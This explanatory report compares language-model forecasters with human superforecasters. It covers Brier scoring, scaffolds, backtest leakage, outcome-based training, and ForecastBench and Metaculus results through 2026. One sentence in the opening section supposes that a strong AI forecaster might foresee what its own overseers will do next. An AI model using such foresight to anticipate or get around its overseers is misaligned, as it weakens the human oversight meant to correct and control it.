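# Strategic Consequences of Language Models That Forecast Better Than Humans

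## How forecasts are scored and how a language model makes one

Judgmental forecasting means using research and reasoning to estimate the probability of a future event, usually one too unusual for a statistical model to handle alone. Governments, companies and investors have long paid people to forecast such things as whether a government will fall before June or a central bank will cut rates at its next meeting. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make these forecasts too, and by the middle of 2026 the best of them scored about as well as top human forecasters on some tests. If they keep improving, the owner of the better forecaster may gain an advantage over rivals or power over the people whose actions it predicts, and an AI system that forecasts well might foresee what its own overseers will do next. The size of these effects depends on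 how much better the forecasts are, so this section first explains how to measure that.

### Questions, answers and memory

A forecasting question names an event, a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. A precise rule can be hard to write. When the blogger Scott Alexander tried out a commercial forecasting system for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), he wanted to know whether a new philanthropic project would end the common cold. He had to turn that into something like "will the US rate of colds fall by half by 2040?", which still doesn't specify whether the number of colds must halve or the number of people who catch one. The question resolves when the answer becomes known, and forecasts on it can then be scored.

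Many forecasting questions come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. Others, such as whether protests in Niger will rise by 10% over the month, are made by filling in templates with public data. ForecastBench, a public benchmark for AI forecasters, uses both kinds.

A language model learns from text written up to some date, called its training cutoff. A model with a 2025 cutoff can answer from memory who won the 2024 US election, so only questions that resolve after the cutoff test its foresight. But *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) points out that published cutoffs are estimates, and that later rounds of training can give a model newer facts. The benchmark therefore admits only questions that nobody can yet answer on the day the forecasts are due.

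Testing a model on live questions means waiting for them to resolve. To get results sooner, researchers run backtests, which use questions that have already resolved but whose answers the model should not know. *OpenForecaster* explains that anything after the model's training cutoff is effectively the future for the model. This holds only if no later information leaks in through a search engine, and preventing such leaks takes a fair amount of work.

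### Superforecasters

The human standard in most of these tests goes back to a contest. Between 2011 and 2015 the research arm of the US intelligence community, IARPA, funded five university groups to predict hundreds of events of the sort its analysts worry about. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* gives naval clashes in the South China Sea and Spanish–German bond spreads as examples. The Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led, won. It recruited thousands of volunteers online, and each year, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, it named the top 2% "superforecasters" and put them in teams together for the following year. (Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) gives 2,800 volunteers and sixty superforecasters, which is about the same proportion.)

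*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the top 2% of a crowd of forecasters mostly kept their accuracy two years in a row, across hundreds of questions and many topics. This suggests they were not just lucky. When thousands of people guess, some do well by luck, but lucky people fall back the next year.

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues credit the win to spotting talented forecasters, training people in probabilistic reasoning, having forecasters work in teams, grouping the best into elite teams, and combining forecasts with better algorithms. The algorithms pooled the volunteers' probabilities and moved the result closer to 0 or 1. Builders of AI forecasters have since used the same adjustment.

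### The Brier score

IARPA ranked the groups by the Brier score, and most research on AI forecasting still uses it. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. Say 70% and see the event happen, and the score is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Say 70% and see it fail, and the score is 0.49. Lower is better, and anyone who answers 50% to everything gets exactly 0.25. (The original version of the score, which the tournament used, also adds the squared gap for the "no" side and so doubles every number. Older figures need halving before anyone compares them with newer ones.)

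Now suppose the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster reports *r*. With probability *p* the event happens and the score is (1 − r)²; otherwise it is r². On average, then:

expected score = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (p − r)²

The term p(1 − p) measures the randomness of the event itself. It does not depend on *r*, so a forecaster who knows only the true chance cannot reduce it. The term (p − r)² measures the forecaster's own error. If the true chance *p* is 0.9 and the forecaster reports *r* = 0.9, the expected score is 0.09. Reporting 0.8 instead worsens the expected score by 0.01, to 0.10.

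Because (p − r)² is smallest when r equals p, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. A scoring rule with this property is called proper, though the guarantee assumes that the forecast does not itself affect the event. Using the absolute gap instead of the squared one loses this property. Someone who believes 70% then expects a penalty of 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r, or 0.7 − 0.4r, which shrinks as *r* grows, so their best strategy is to report 100%. The other proper rule in common use is the log score, the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. It punishes confident mistakes much more harshly than the Brier score does. If a forecast gives 100% to an event that does not happen, the penalty is 1 under Brier and infinite under the log score.

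Gaps between forecasters look tiny on the Brier scale. A gap of 0.01 separates someone who knows the true chances from someone who is ten percentage points off on every question, and a gap of 0.02 corresponds to being about fourteen points off. Between two imperfect forecasters, the same gap reflects a smaller difference in error. If the better one is already ten points off, a rival who scores 0.02 worse is about seventeen points off. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) gives ForecastBench scores of 0.145 for the median answer from a survey of the public and 0.111 for the median superforecaster answer, a gap of 0.034. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) equated a gap of 0.017 with roughly one year of progress in language models.

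Luck can easily hide gaps of this size. Where the true chance is 0.9, a forecaster who says 0.9 beats one who says 0.8 by 0.03 each time the event happens and loses by 0.17 each time it does not, so one surprise cancels the lead from five or six ordinary results. The better forecaster's expected advantage is 0.01 per question, and it takes about 150 independent questions of this kind for that advantage to reach two standard errors. Real question sets are less uniform. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) compared twelve configurations of AI forecasters on 400 questions and found that the choice of question explained 62% of the variation in scores, while the choice of configuration explained under 3%.

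So if one forecaster has a Brier score of 0.11 on one set of questions and another has 0.19 on a different set, we can't tell from the scores who is better. Tournaments therefore often use relative scores. The forecasting platform Metaculus, for example, has a peer score, which measures how far a forecaster's log score is above or below the average of everyone else's on the same question.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. It is a virtue, but a forecaster can have it and still be useless. Suppose that 40% of the questions in a set resolve yes. Someone who says 40% every time has perfect calibration and scores 0.24. Someone else sorts the questions into two equal piles, says 10% for one and 70% for the other, and gets both frequencies right. Calibration is again perfect, but the score is 0.15. The improvement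 of 0.09 comes from discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If the same forecaster hedges and says 20% and 60% for those piles, the score slips to 0.16. In general:

Brier score = base-rate uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

which in the hedged case is 0.24 − 0.09 + 0.01. The split is useful because a formula applied afterwards can repair miscalibration, whereas discrimination takes better information or better reasoning. In an early contest that Metaculus ran between bots and its Pro Forecasters (people with proven records whom it pays to set a benchmark), the best bot and the Pros were both well calibrated. The Pros were still more accurate, and the whole difference lay in discrimination.

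### Which humans?

"Better than humans" can mean better than the public, a single superforecaster, the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, or a market price, and some of these are much harder to beat than others.

On the first ForecastBench set, each question drew about 49 answers from the public and about eight from superforecasters. The benchmark uses the median of each group's answers. Alur and colleagues show that using the mean instead worsens the public's score from 0.145 to 0.159, probably because a few extreme answers shift the mean. The median of eight superforecasters' answers will also usually be more accurate than a typical superforecaster in the group, because their errors partly cancel. A bot that matches the median is therefore probably more accurate than many individual superforecasters.

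A model that has outscored individual superforecasters has not necessarily outscored a team of them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the superforecasters in ForecastBench worked largely alone, in July 2024, and updated their forecasts little, whereas they normally debate and revise them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a stake in the answer, but the Good Judgment Project's randomised trials found that teams outperform individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, also concedes in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) that comparison with a 2024 baseline grows less reliable with time.

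A market price combines what its traders know. On 76 ForecastBench questions taken from forecasting platforms, the market price scored 0.097, slightly better than the public median (0.104) but clearly worse than the superforecaster median (0.074). Prices in heavily traded markets are harder to beat.

Market prices also cause a problem that the other standards do not, because an AI system can read them. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) gave six models access to the market price, and all six moved to about the crowd's score, with none reliably better. A system that has seen the price may therefore score well by doing little more than copying it. Copying is sensible in practice, but it will not help on the many questions that have no market.

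### From question to probability

The simplest way to get a forecast from a language model is to paste in the question and ask for a number. Competitive bots put a scaffold around the model, meaning software that searches, divides up the work, runs several attempts and combines the results.

Cassi's system led the ForecastBench table in July 2026, and Bastani and colleagues have published the company's outline of its scaffold. The system breaks a question into sub-questions and search queries, retrieves current material through a search service, and filters it for relevance and recency. Several models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 in the version described) then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces a final forecast. If the question comes from a prediction platform and the forecast differs a lot from the market price, a model reviews the forecast and may adjust it.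 This step improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that only details of the design had changed by July 2026.

Alur and colleagues tested the AIA Forecaster, a system from the hedge fund Bridgewater, component by component on 498 ForecastBench questions. Their results are more informative about what each step contributes than Cassi's account, which does not show this for most of the steps.

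| Configuration | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search, average of runs | 0.1230 |
| Search with three queries fixed in advance | 0.1174 |
| Search that the model directs itself, one run | 0.1182 |
| The same, average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Ten runs plus a supervisor | 0.1125 |
| Ten runs plus a calibration correction | 0.1076 |

One way to forecast an event is to split the question into parts. When Alexander asked about the common cold, the system listed four requirements. Vaccines would have to work against more than 200 viruses, the project would have to complete trials in time, people would have to be willing to use nasal sprays for a mild illness, and someone would have to measure the result. If each requirement had an independent 50% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be about 6%. The forecasting company Mantic instead splits questions by scenario. Its model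 describes several ways the event could happen, estimates when each would be likely to happen, and gives each a weight. The weighted scenarios are then combined to give the probability that the event happens before the deadline.

Earlier studies had found that letting a model search barely improved its forecasts, or even made them worse. Alur and colleagues attribute this partly to poor searching. With the weaker of their two search services and queries fixed in advance, the score was hardly better than with no search. The gains came when the model could read one result before deciding what to look up next. Search helped much more on live questions. On 64 market questions that closed in August 2025, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it (lower is better), and the latter is far worse than it would have scored by answering 50% every time. The larger effect is probably due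 partly to stale knowledge, since the live questions came more than a year after the training cutoff of a model such as o3, while the benchmark questions date from July 2024, two months after it.

Murphy added a running notebook to the search loop. After every step, the model must write down its current probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions. This improved accuracy with two Gemini models but had no measurable effect on GPT-5.4, and Murphy does not know why. With the Gemini models, the notebook also cut the spread between repeated runs on market questions by about two thirds.

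**Filtering by date.** A live forecasting system filters out old news, but a backtest has to filter out anything published after the forecast date, which is much harder. For example, a backtest set in July 2024 might include the question of whether Alphabet's share price will reach $190 by December. A search for "Google stock price analysis" can return a page that gives the answer, even when the search engine is set to exclude results after July, because publishers update pages and dates are unreliable. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of their search results leaked something. When they scored every heavily suspect question as if the system had answered 50%, the Brier score moved only from 0.1159 to 0.1166, so leaks do not seem to explain their results. Murphy used four layers of filtering, and a second model still flagged 1.5% of the pages that got through. Those pages came up in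 14 of the 76 audited questions that used web search.

**Making several estimates.** The same system may find different articles and reach different conclusions each time it runs. In an example from Murphy, a model made five forecasts of whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, it began at 50%, dropped to 5% because attempts to rename places usually fail, and rose to 65% when it found the president's executive order. It then found that the site's maps were static images that someone would have to redraw by hand, and submitted 28%. The other four runs missed this. The five forecasts averaged 57%, and the site did not show the name before July.

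The average did worse than the best run there, and it often will. But nobody knows beforehand which run is best, and the average's score is never worse than the runs' mean score. That is because the mean Brier score of several forecasts on one question equals the score of their average plus the variance among them. In the AIA Forecaster, going from one run to ten improved the Brier score by 0.0042, which suggests that runs typically landed six or seven percentage points from their common mean. Most of that gain comes within the first five runs.

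Alur and colleagues tried combining the runs by having a language model read them all and judge between them. This did worse than the plain average (0.1168) because the judging model gave too much weight to outliers. They got a small improvement, 0.0015, from a supervisor model that looks for points on which the runs disagree, searches for facts to settle them, and overrides the average only when it reports high confidence. Murphy tried a version of this method on other ForecastBench questions and found it worse than simple averaging, so combining is the least well supported of the steps.

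Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge, giving perhaps 60% where 85% would be right. The standard remedy is Platt scaling, which in its simplest form converts the probability to log-odds, multiplies by a constant and converts back. With their constant of √3, a forecast of 60% becomes 67% and one of 80% becomes 92%. A forecast on the wrong side of 50% gets worse. The correction improved the score by 0.0064, more than the averaging or the supervisor did. They report the same score, 0.1076, for this correction and for the finished system, which includes the supervisor, so it is unclear whether the supervisor adds anything once the correction is in place.

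The superforecasters' median also improved with the correction, and the best constant for them was 1.72, almost exactly √3. A fair comparison would therefore apply the correction to both humans and models. Not every model needs it, perhaps because newer models hedge less. Cassi skips the step because it finds that current models are already well calibrated, and Murphy saw no clear gain from it with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

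Good scaffolding improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models, according to the review *AI Forecasting in 2026*. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) also suggest that scaffolding matters. Metaculus enters its own single-prompt bots, and the best of them fell from 2nd place in the second quarter of 2025 to 14th that autumn and 18th the next spring, as rivals' scaffolds improved. But a strong enough model can apparently make up for a plain scaffold. xAI's entry, which averaged eight forecasts from a preview of its Grok 4.20 model with search tools and a programming environment, tied with Cassi's far more elaborate system in early 2026.

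### Training on outcomes

The methods described so far leave the model unchanged, but it can also be trained on how events turned out, using reinforcement learning. The trainers collect questions that resolved after the model's cutoff. The model attempts each question several times, reasoning its way to a probability, and each attempt earns a reward based on its Brier score. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the reasoning behind the better attempts more likely. A single outcome can reward a bad forecast, since an event with a true chance of 30% sometimes happens, and the attempts that gave it too high a probability then score best. Over thousands of questions this luck averages out, and because the Brier score is proper, honest probabilities earn the highest reward on average.

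*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) showed that reinforcement learning on outcomes could bring a small model level with much larger ones. The clearest numbers are in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026). Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, on about 10,000 questions of the form "will this happen before that date?". Mantic's research agents had gathered background for each question beforehand. Mantic then tested the model on unseen questions from a Metaculus tournament, using a log score on which constant answers of 50% earn 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above Gemini 3 Pro's. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to what actually happened rose from about 65% to about 69%.

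Training added 7 points when the model had the prepared background and Mantic's tool for building scenarios, but only 3 points without them. The trained model also made different mistakes from the large commercial models, which made it useful to average its forecasts with theirs. The best mixture of five forecasts that Mantic could find included two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

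Mantic's model learns to weigh evidence that another system has collected. Afifi and colleagues included search in the training, so the reward also shapes what the model looks up. They trained a small open model on 2,113 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with the market price hidden. Its calibration error fell by 31%. Its searches per question fell from 3.8 to 2.25, largely because it stopped repeating queries that had returned nothing.

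They also report that the trained model scored better than every commercial model they tested. It scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, on 265 questions chosen because the market's forecasts were uncertain. A gap of 0.002 on so few questions could easily be due to chance, so this result is weaker than the change in the model's habits. Both scores are also slightly worse than the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% every time, while the crowd scored 0.189.

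*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that training on outcomes usually improves the Brier score by 5–10%, but warns that after enough passes a model may start to give forecasts close to 0% or 100%, a likely sign that it has stopped doing real research. One remedy is to stop training early.

### Time and cost

In July 2026, Alexander put his question about colds to a system from the company FutureSearch. Within two minutes the system was running three sub-agents and had read 16 websites. After five minutes it answered 7%, with 212 sources, and charged $8. A rival system answered 8.8%, and Alexander also asked a human superforecaster, who said 5–10%. Nobody will know before 2040 whether any of them was right, so their agreement shows only that the machines' answers were in the range an expert would give.

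Research systems can be even cheaper. Murphy's system takes one to eight minutes per question, and a full test of 400 questions with five runs each cost about $250, or roughly 60 cents a question. Afifi and colleagues put the cost at 24 cents a question with Claude Opus 4.5 and about one cent with their small trained model. Astral Codex Ten estimates that having a team of human superforecasters research a question like the one about colds would take weeks of work and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

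## How language models compare with the best human forecasters

By late 2026 the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best human ones on questions that resolve within a few months. This is usually called parity, meaning that there is no statistically significant difference between their results in a test. Parity doesn't prove that the two are equally accurate, because a test can be too small to detect a real gap. No live test has yet shown AI to be clearly better. Most of the evidence comes from ForecastBench and two series of Metaculus tournaments, one in which bots compete against paid professionals and one that anyone can enter.

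### Early claims and leaky backtests

Claims that AI had already overtaken human forecasters date from 2024. That September the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, presented a bot called FiveThirtyNine as superhuman. On 177 Metaculus questions that had already resolved, the bot had a Brier score of 0.0934, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd. A lead of 0.0018 on so few questions could easily be luck. The bot also led only after a calibration correction, which its makers did not apply to the crowd's forecasts. Without the correction, it scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. Danny Halawi, another forecasting researcher, informally tested the bot on different questions and did not reproduce the result.

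This was a backtest, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) argues that backtests can leak the answer in many ways, some of which don't involve search. Suppose that in 2026 a researcher collects questions that have already resolved, and one asks whether a certain minister will resign before 2030. The question can have resolved this early only if the minister resigned, so its presence in the set gives away the answer.

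A search engine can also leak information about an outcome when every page it returns was published before the forecast date. It ranks pages by their relevance today, so an obscure article about a company may come first because the company later collapsed. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes a different problem in a rival backtest, which uses a filter that is given the answer to each question. The filter withheld a legitimate forecast of an award nomination, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast matched the result.

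Wang and colleagues built a backtest, FABench, that avoids these problems as far as possible. Agents answer 287 questions as if the date were 1 July 2026. They can search the live web and an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before that day. A second model, which sees neither the question nor the answer, withholds any web page that contains later information or whose date is unclear. In the web-only runs, it withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. When the researchers had it review 3,087 pages again with more effort, they found 14 that it should have withheld the first time.

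The best agent's squared error was only about 31% lower than that from answering 50% every time. But these were hard questions, and on the 54 with a Polymarket price, the leading agents did about as well as the market. The environment blocked prediction-market sites, so the agents could not look up the prices there. The sample is small, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote some of the questions when the outcomes were already visible, a problem that a live test avoids.

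### How ForecastBench compares people and models that answered different questions

ForecastBench issues 500 questions every two weeks. Half are template-based dataset questions and half are market questions, and the two halves count equally. One dataset question asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record for the 400-metre individual medley a month later. The market questions come from Polymarket, Metaculus and two similar platforms. One asked whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025.

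The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often call for judgment about one-off events. Dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data and working out how often something happens, which suits a language model. But Good Judgment points out that the market questions include whether Messi will score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which has little in common with the problems governments bring to forecasters.

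The human baseline comes from 39 superforecasters who each made one set of forecasts on 21 July 2024 (Dominus, 2026, *The Copier Line*). A model released in 2026 can't take the same test because most of those questions have resolved, so the institute adjusts every score for the difficulty of its question.

For a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due:

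adjusted score = forecaster's squared error − market's squared error

On these questions, the benchmark measures how much a forecaster improves on the market price. Suppose the price was 80% and the event happened, so the market's error is 0.04. A forecaster who said 90% has an error of 0.01 and an adjusted score of −0.03, which is better than the market. A forecaster who said 60% has an error of 0.16 and an adjusted score of +0.12, which is worse.

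Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from forecasters' scores. It treats each score as the sum of the forecaster's skill, the question's difficulty and noise, and finds the values that fit best. This works because some models answer both old and new questions. If the same models score 0.02 worse on the new set, the new set is probably 0.02 harder, so the institute improves the score of a new forecaster that answered only that set by 0.02. It drops models from this calculation once they are more than a year past their training cutoff, because their outdated knowledge would make new questions look harder than they are.

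### From a clear gap to parity

In the first ForecastBench results, superforecasters ranked first and the public's median forecast ranked second, ahead of every model. By October 2025, the public had fallen to 22nd, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. The superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 (lower is better). The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, and GPT-4, released two years earlier, scored 0.131. Compared with answering 50% every time, the superforecasters had 68% less error and GPT-4.5 had 60% less.

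At about that time, the statistician Nate Silver predicted on a podcast that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two. Bastani and colleagues agreed with Cowen. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and at that rate they would match top human forecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

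In July 2026, slightly earlier than expected, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. The superforecasters' median forecast still ranked first overall, and Cassi's system ranked highest among the AI entries. The p-value for the gap between them was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was around 15%, which is too high to rule out equal accuracy but is not strong evidence for it.

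AI had already caught up with the superforecasters on dataset questions alone in May, and 17 entries ranked above them in a provisional table by July. Cassi's system also ranked above them on market questions, which no AI had done before. The institute described the overall results as "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance".

### The frozen human baseline

Good Judgment objected that the models keep improving while the human baseline dates from July 2024. That baseline is still an accurate record of how well the superforecasters did on those questions, but nobody can compare them directly with a 2026 model. GPT-4.5 already had no questions in common with them, so Bastani and colleagues had to link the two through other models that had answered some of each one's questions. Small differences become less reliable as more links are added.

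Superforecasters may also be better now than they were then. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis. If so, the models have matched people who had much weaker tools than forecasters have today.

The comparison is simpler on market questions because both sides are scored relative to the market price. The superforecasters beat the price by 0.0173 and Cassi's system beat it by 0.0220. But only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved, and Dominus puts the 95% interval for their lead over the market at 0.0016 to 0.0354. The interval for Cassi's system is 0.0055 to 0.0403. Cassi's system therefore ranks first on market questions by 0.0047, but the margin of error on each score is three to four times that difference.

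Dominus also checked whether the choice of questions favored the humans. Forecasters tend to do best relative to the market when the price is near 50%, so a baseline with many such questions would overstate the humans' skill. Correcting for this changed the superforecasters' lead over the market by only 0.0006. The comparison still assumes that prices were as hard to beat in 2024 as in 2026, which may not be true if more bots are now trading.

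The published scores can also mislead because they can change when the forecasts have not. ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so that answering 50% every time gives 50 and perfect foresight gives 100. For market questions, it first adds the average difficulty of all the questions to the adjusted Brier score. In August 2026 this gave the superforecasters a Brier score of −0.0173 + 0.0769 = 0.0596, for an index of 75.6. In April, when the average difficulty was lower, the same forecasts had earned 80.3, so someone who compared the two tables might wrongly conclude that the superforecasters had got worse.

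The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. They and current models would answer the same questions, so their results could be compared without a chain of adjustments. Good Judgment would also like both to update their forecasts over time, on questions that decision makers choose.

### Are the models copying the market?

For each market question, ForecastBench gives tournament entrants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that several models were simply copying this price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment complains that the July announcement does not mention this problem and that nobody has checked whether the leading systems do the same.

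The superforecasters could also see the market price for all 90 of their market questions, and some used it. One wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right. It is therefore more useful to compare how much the models and the superforecasters each added to the information they were given.

Dominus tested 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI, on their market questions and found that 442 were reliably worse than the market. Two, Cassi's system and the superforecasters, appeared to beat the market, but no forecaster was reliably better once the analysis allowed for the number of tests. About 90 of the 527 might have been truly no better or worse than the market, and luck alone would make about two of those 90 appear to beat it.

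Dominus argues that these two deserve more credit than they get after the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, because the institute singled it out for topping the table, and the new analysis largely reused the results that had put it there.

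The test also puts forecasters at a disadvantage, because it compares them with the price on the due date, which is ten days newer than the price they received and has a Brier score 0.0076 better. A forecaster could improve on the price it received and still lose. Even so, 75% of the systems on the leaderboard did no better than they would have by submitting the older price unchanged.

The institute runs its own simple models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. Their median score on the Brier Index is 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price exactly would score 70.9, so these models usually make the forecast worse when they depart from the price.

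The *Financial Times* tested an AI forecaster on US Federal Reserve decisions, according to a summary by Good Judgment. The AI did about as well as the market, and it cited market-based trackers as a main source in its explanations. Good Judgment says that superforecasters beat the market on the same kind of question. In September 2025, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. But when a cut happens, a forecast of 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score by less than 0.01, and the Fed makes only about eight such decisions a year, so it would take a long time to show from these alone that the superforecasters had an edge.

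The best systems are probably doing real forecasting. Copying the market can't explain how agents in FABench matched the market's accuracy with prediction-market sites blocked, or how Cassi beat the market, if its lead is real. But copying can bring a weak model's score close to the market's, so a high rank on ForecastBench's market questions is poor evidence that a particular system is doing real forecasting.

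### Bots against professionals

Metaculus runs a tournament series, now called FutureEval, that avoids both problems. It recruits humans to compete in the same season as the bots, and it hides the humans' forecasts. A team of ten Pro Forecasters competes against a team of the ten best bots.

In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether the US government would have designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 1 May. The Pros answered a random third of these. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had only the last 90 minutes. Metaculus picked the ten bots by their results on the other 198 questions, so that a bot could not get onto the team through luck on the questions the Pros answered. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median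 of its members' forecasts.

Metaculus scores the teams against each other like this:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

Both probabilities are for what actually happened, and the score is an average over all the questions. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. At −20, the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and at −1, about 1% less.

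| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer figure with a p-value of 0.935. If the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least this large more than nine times in ten. The interval in the last row, which is derived from that p-value, includes a lead of about 6% for either team in the probability assigned to the actual outcome, so these results don't show which team is better.

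For the first four seasons, the bots showed no sign of catching up. Metaculus thinks their true level could have been around −15 the whole time. Almost the whole gap then disappeared between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. The change between spring and summer was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.784).

In its July 2026 criticism of ForecastBench, Good Judgment cited Metaculus' finding that the Pros had won every season "by a large margin". That was a fair description of the results available before the spring results came out in September. Good Judgment's other reservation, that all of these questions are short-term, still applies. Skill on them may not carry over to long-range or conditional questions.

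In spring the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots were slightly behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and ahead on numeric ones (+3.47), where a forecaster spreads probability over a range of values. Metaculus warns against drawing strong conclusions from this difference because there were few questions of each type.

Bots can also gain an unfair advantage on numeric questions. If the answer must be a whole number, such as the number of aircraft Airbus delivers in a month, a bot can raise its score by putting all its probability on whole numbers and none on the decimals between them, without knowing any more about deliveries. This is tedious for humans, who have to draw their forecasts by hand on a screen. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it notices the problem.

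Individual bots still trail the best Pros. In spring, nine of the ten Pros scored above every bot. In summer, only four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places.

A team of bots can be level with a team of Pros even though the best Pros beat every bot, partly because bots gain from being pooled. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The Pros probably gain less from pooling because they have seen one another's forecasts before they submit their own. An individual Pro's score therefore already includes some of the benefit of teamwork and overstates how well that person would do alone.

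But pooling works only with good forecasters. Wilson reports that the median forecast of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08, about as badly as the ten best bots did in 2024.

Building a competitive bot does not seem to take a large company. Hobbyists made seven of the top ten bots in the spring tournament, including two of the top three.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is open to humans and bots, and runs three times a year with about fifty questions, such as who will win the elections in Nepal or whether the US will attack Iran. Mantic's bot came eighth in summer 2025 and fourth that autumn. Preseen's bot came third in spring 2026, behind two humans. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that an AI won the Cup for the first time in summer 2026. On 20 August, shortly before that season ended, a bot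 called laertes was leading with 661 points, ahead of a human with 621, and bots held five of the top ten places.

Astral Codex Ten judged after the spring Cup that humans and AI were in a "statistical dead heat", and a single win does little to change that judgment. Luck has a large effect on these rankings, as FutureEval's results show. On its 99 shared questions in spring, the best Pro's average score was about five points higher than the best bot's, but each average was uncertain by about six points in either direction. A Cup has half as many questions, which makes the uncertainty about 1.4 times as large, so one season is too short to reliably distinguish the best forecaster from the tenth best. As more good bots enter, it also becomes more likely that one of them will finish first by luck.

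The results of the four successive seasons are more persuasive together than any one of them is alone. AI's best finish rose from eighth to fourth to third to first, which would be unlikely if bots were not getting better, though the extra entrants may account for some of the rise. De Neufville compares the Cup to an exhibition match and thinks it can't establish that bots are the equals of top humans, but he says they are now close, which they were not a year earlier.

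Percentile rankings from the Cup need particular care because the Cup rewards answering many questions, and entrants who answer only a few finish low however good they are. In spring 2026, one of Metaculus' own simple bots finished 33rd of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%. It was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, which put it below the middle of that group.

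De Neufville's account of Preseen's system suggests that AI reaches human accuracy by doing more research than human forecasters do. For one Cup question, the system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from PDF files on the election board's website. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the pope's travel plans. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take a human forecaster a week. People often rely on judgment because they don't have time for that much analysis, so a system that can do it quickly may need less judgment. The system may still fail to open a web page that any person could read, or be overconfident in its reasoning.

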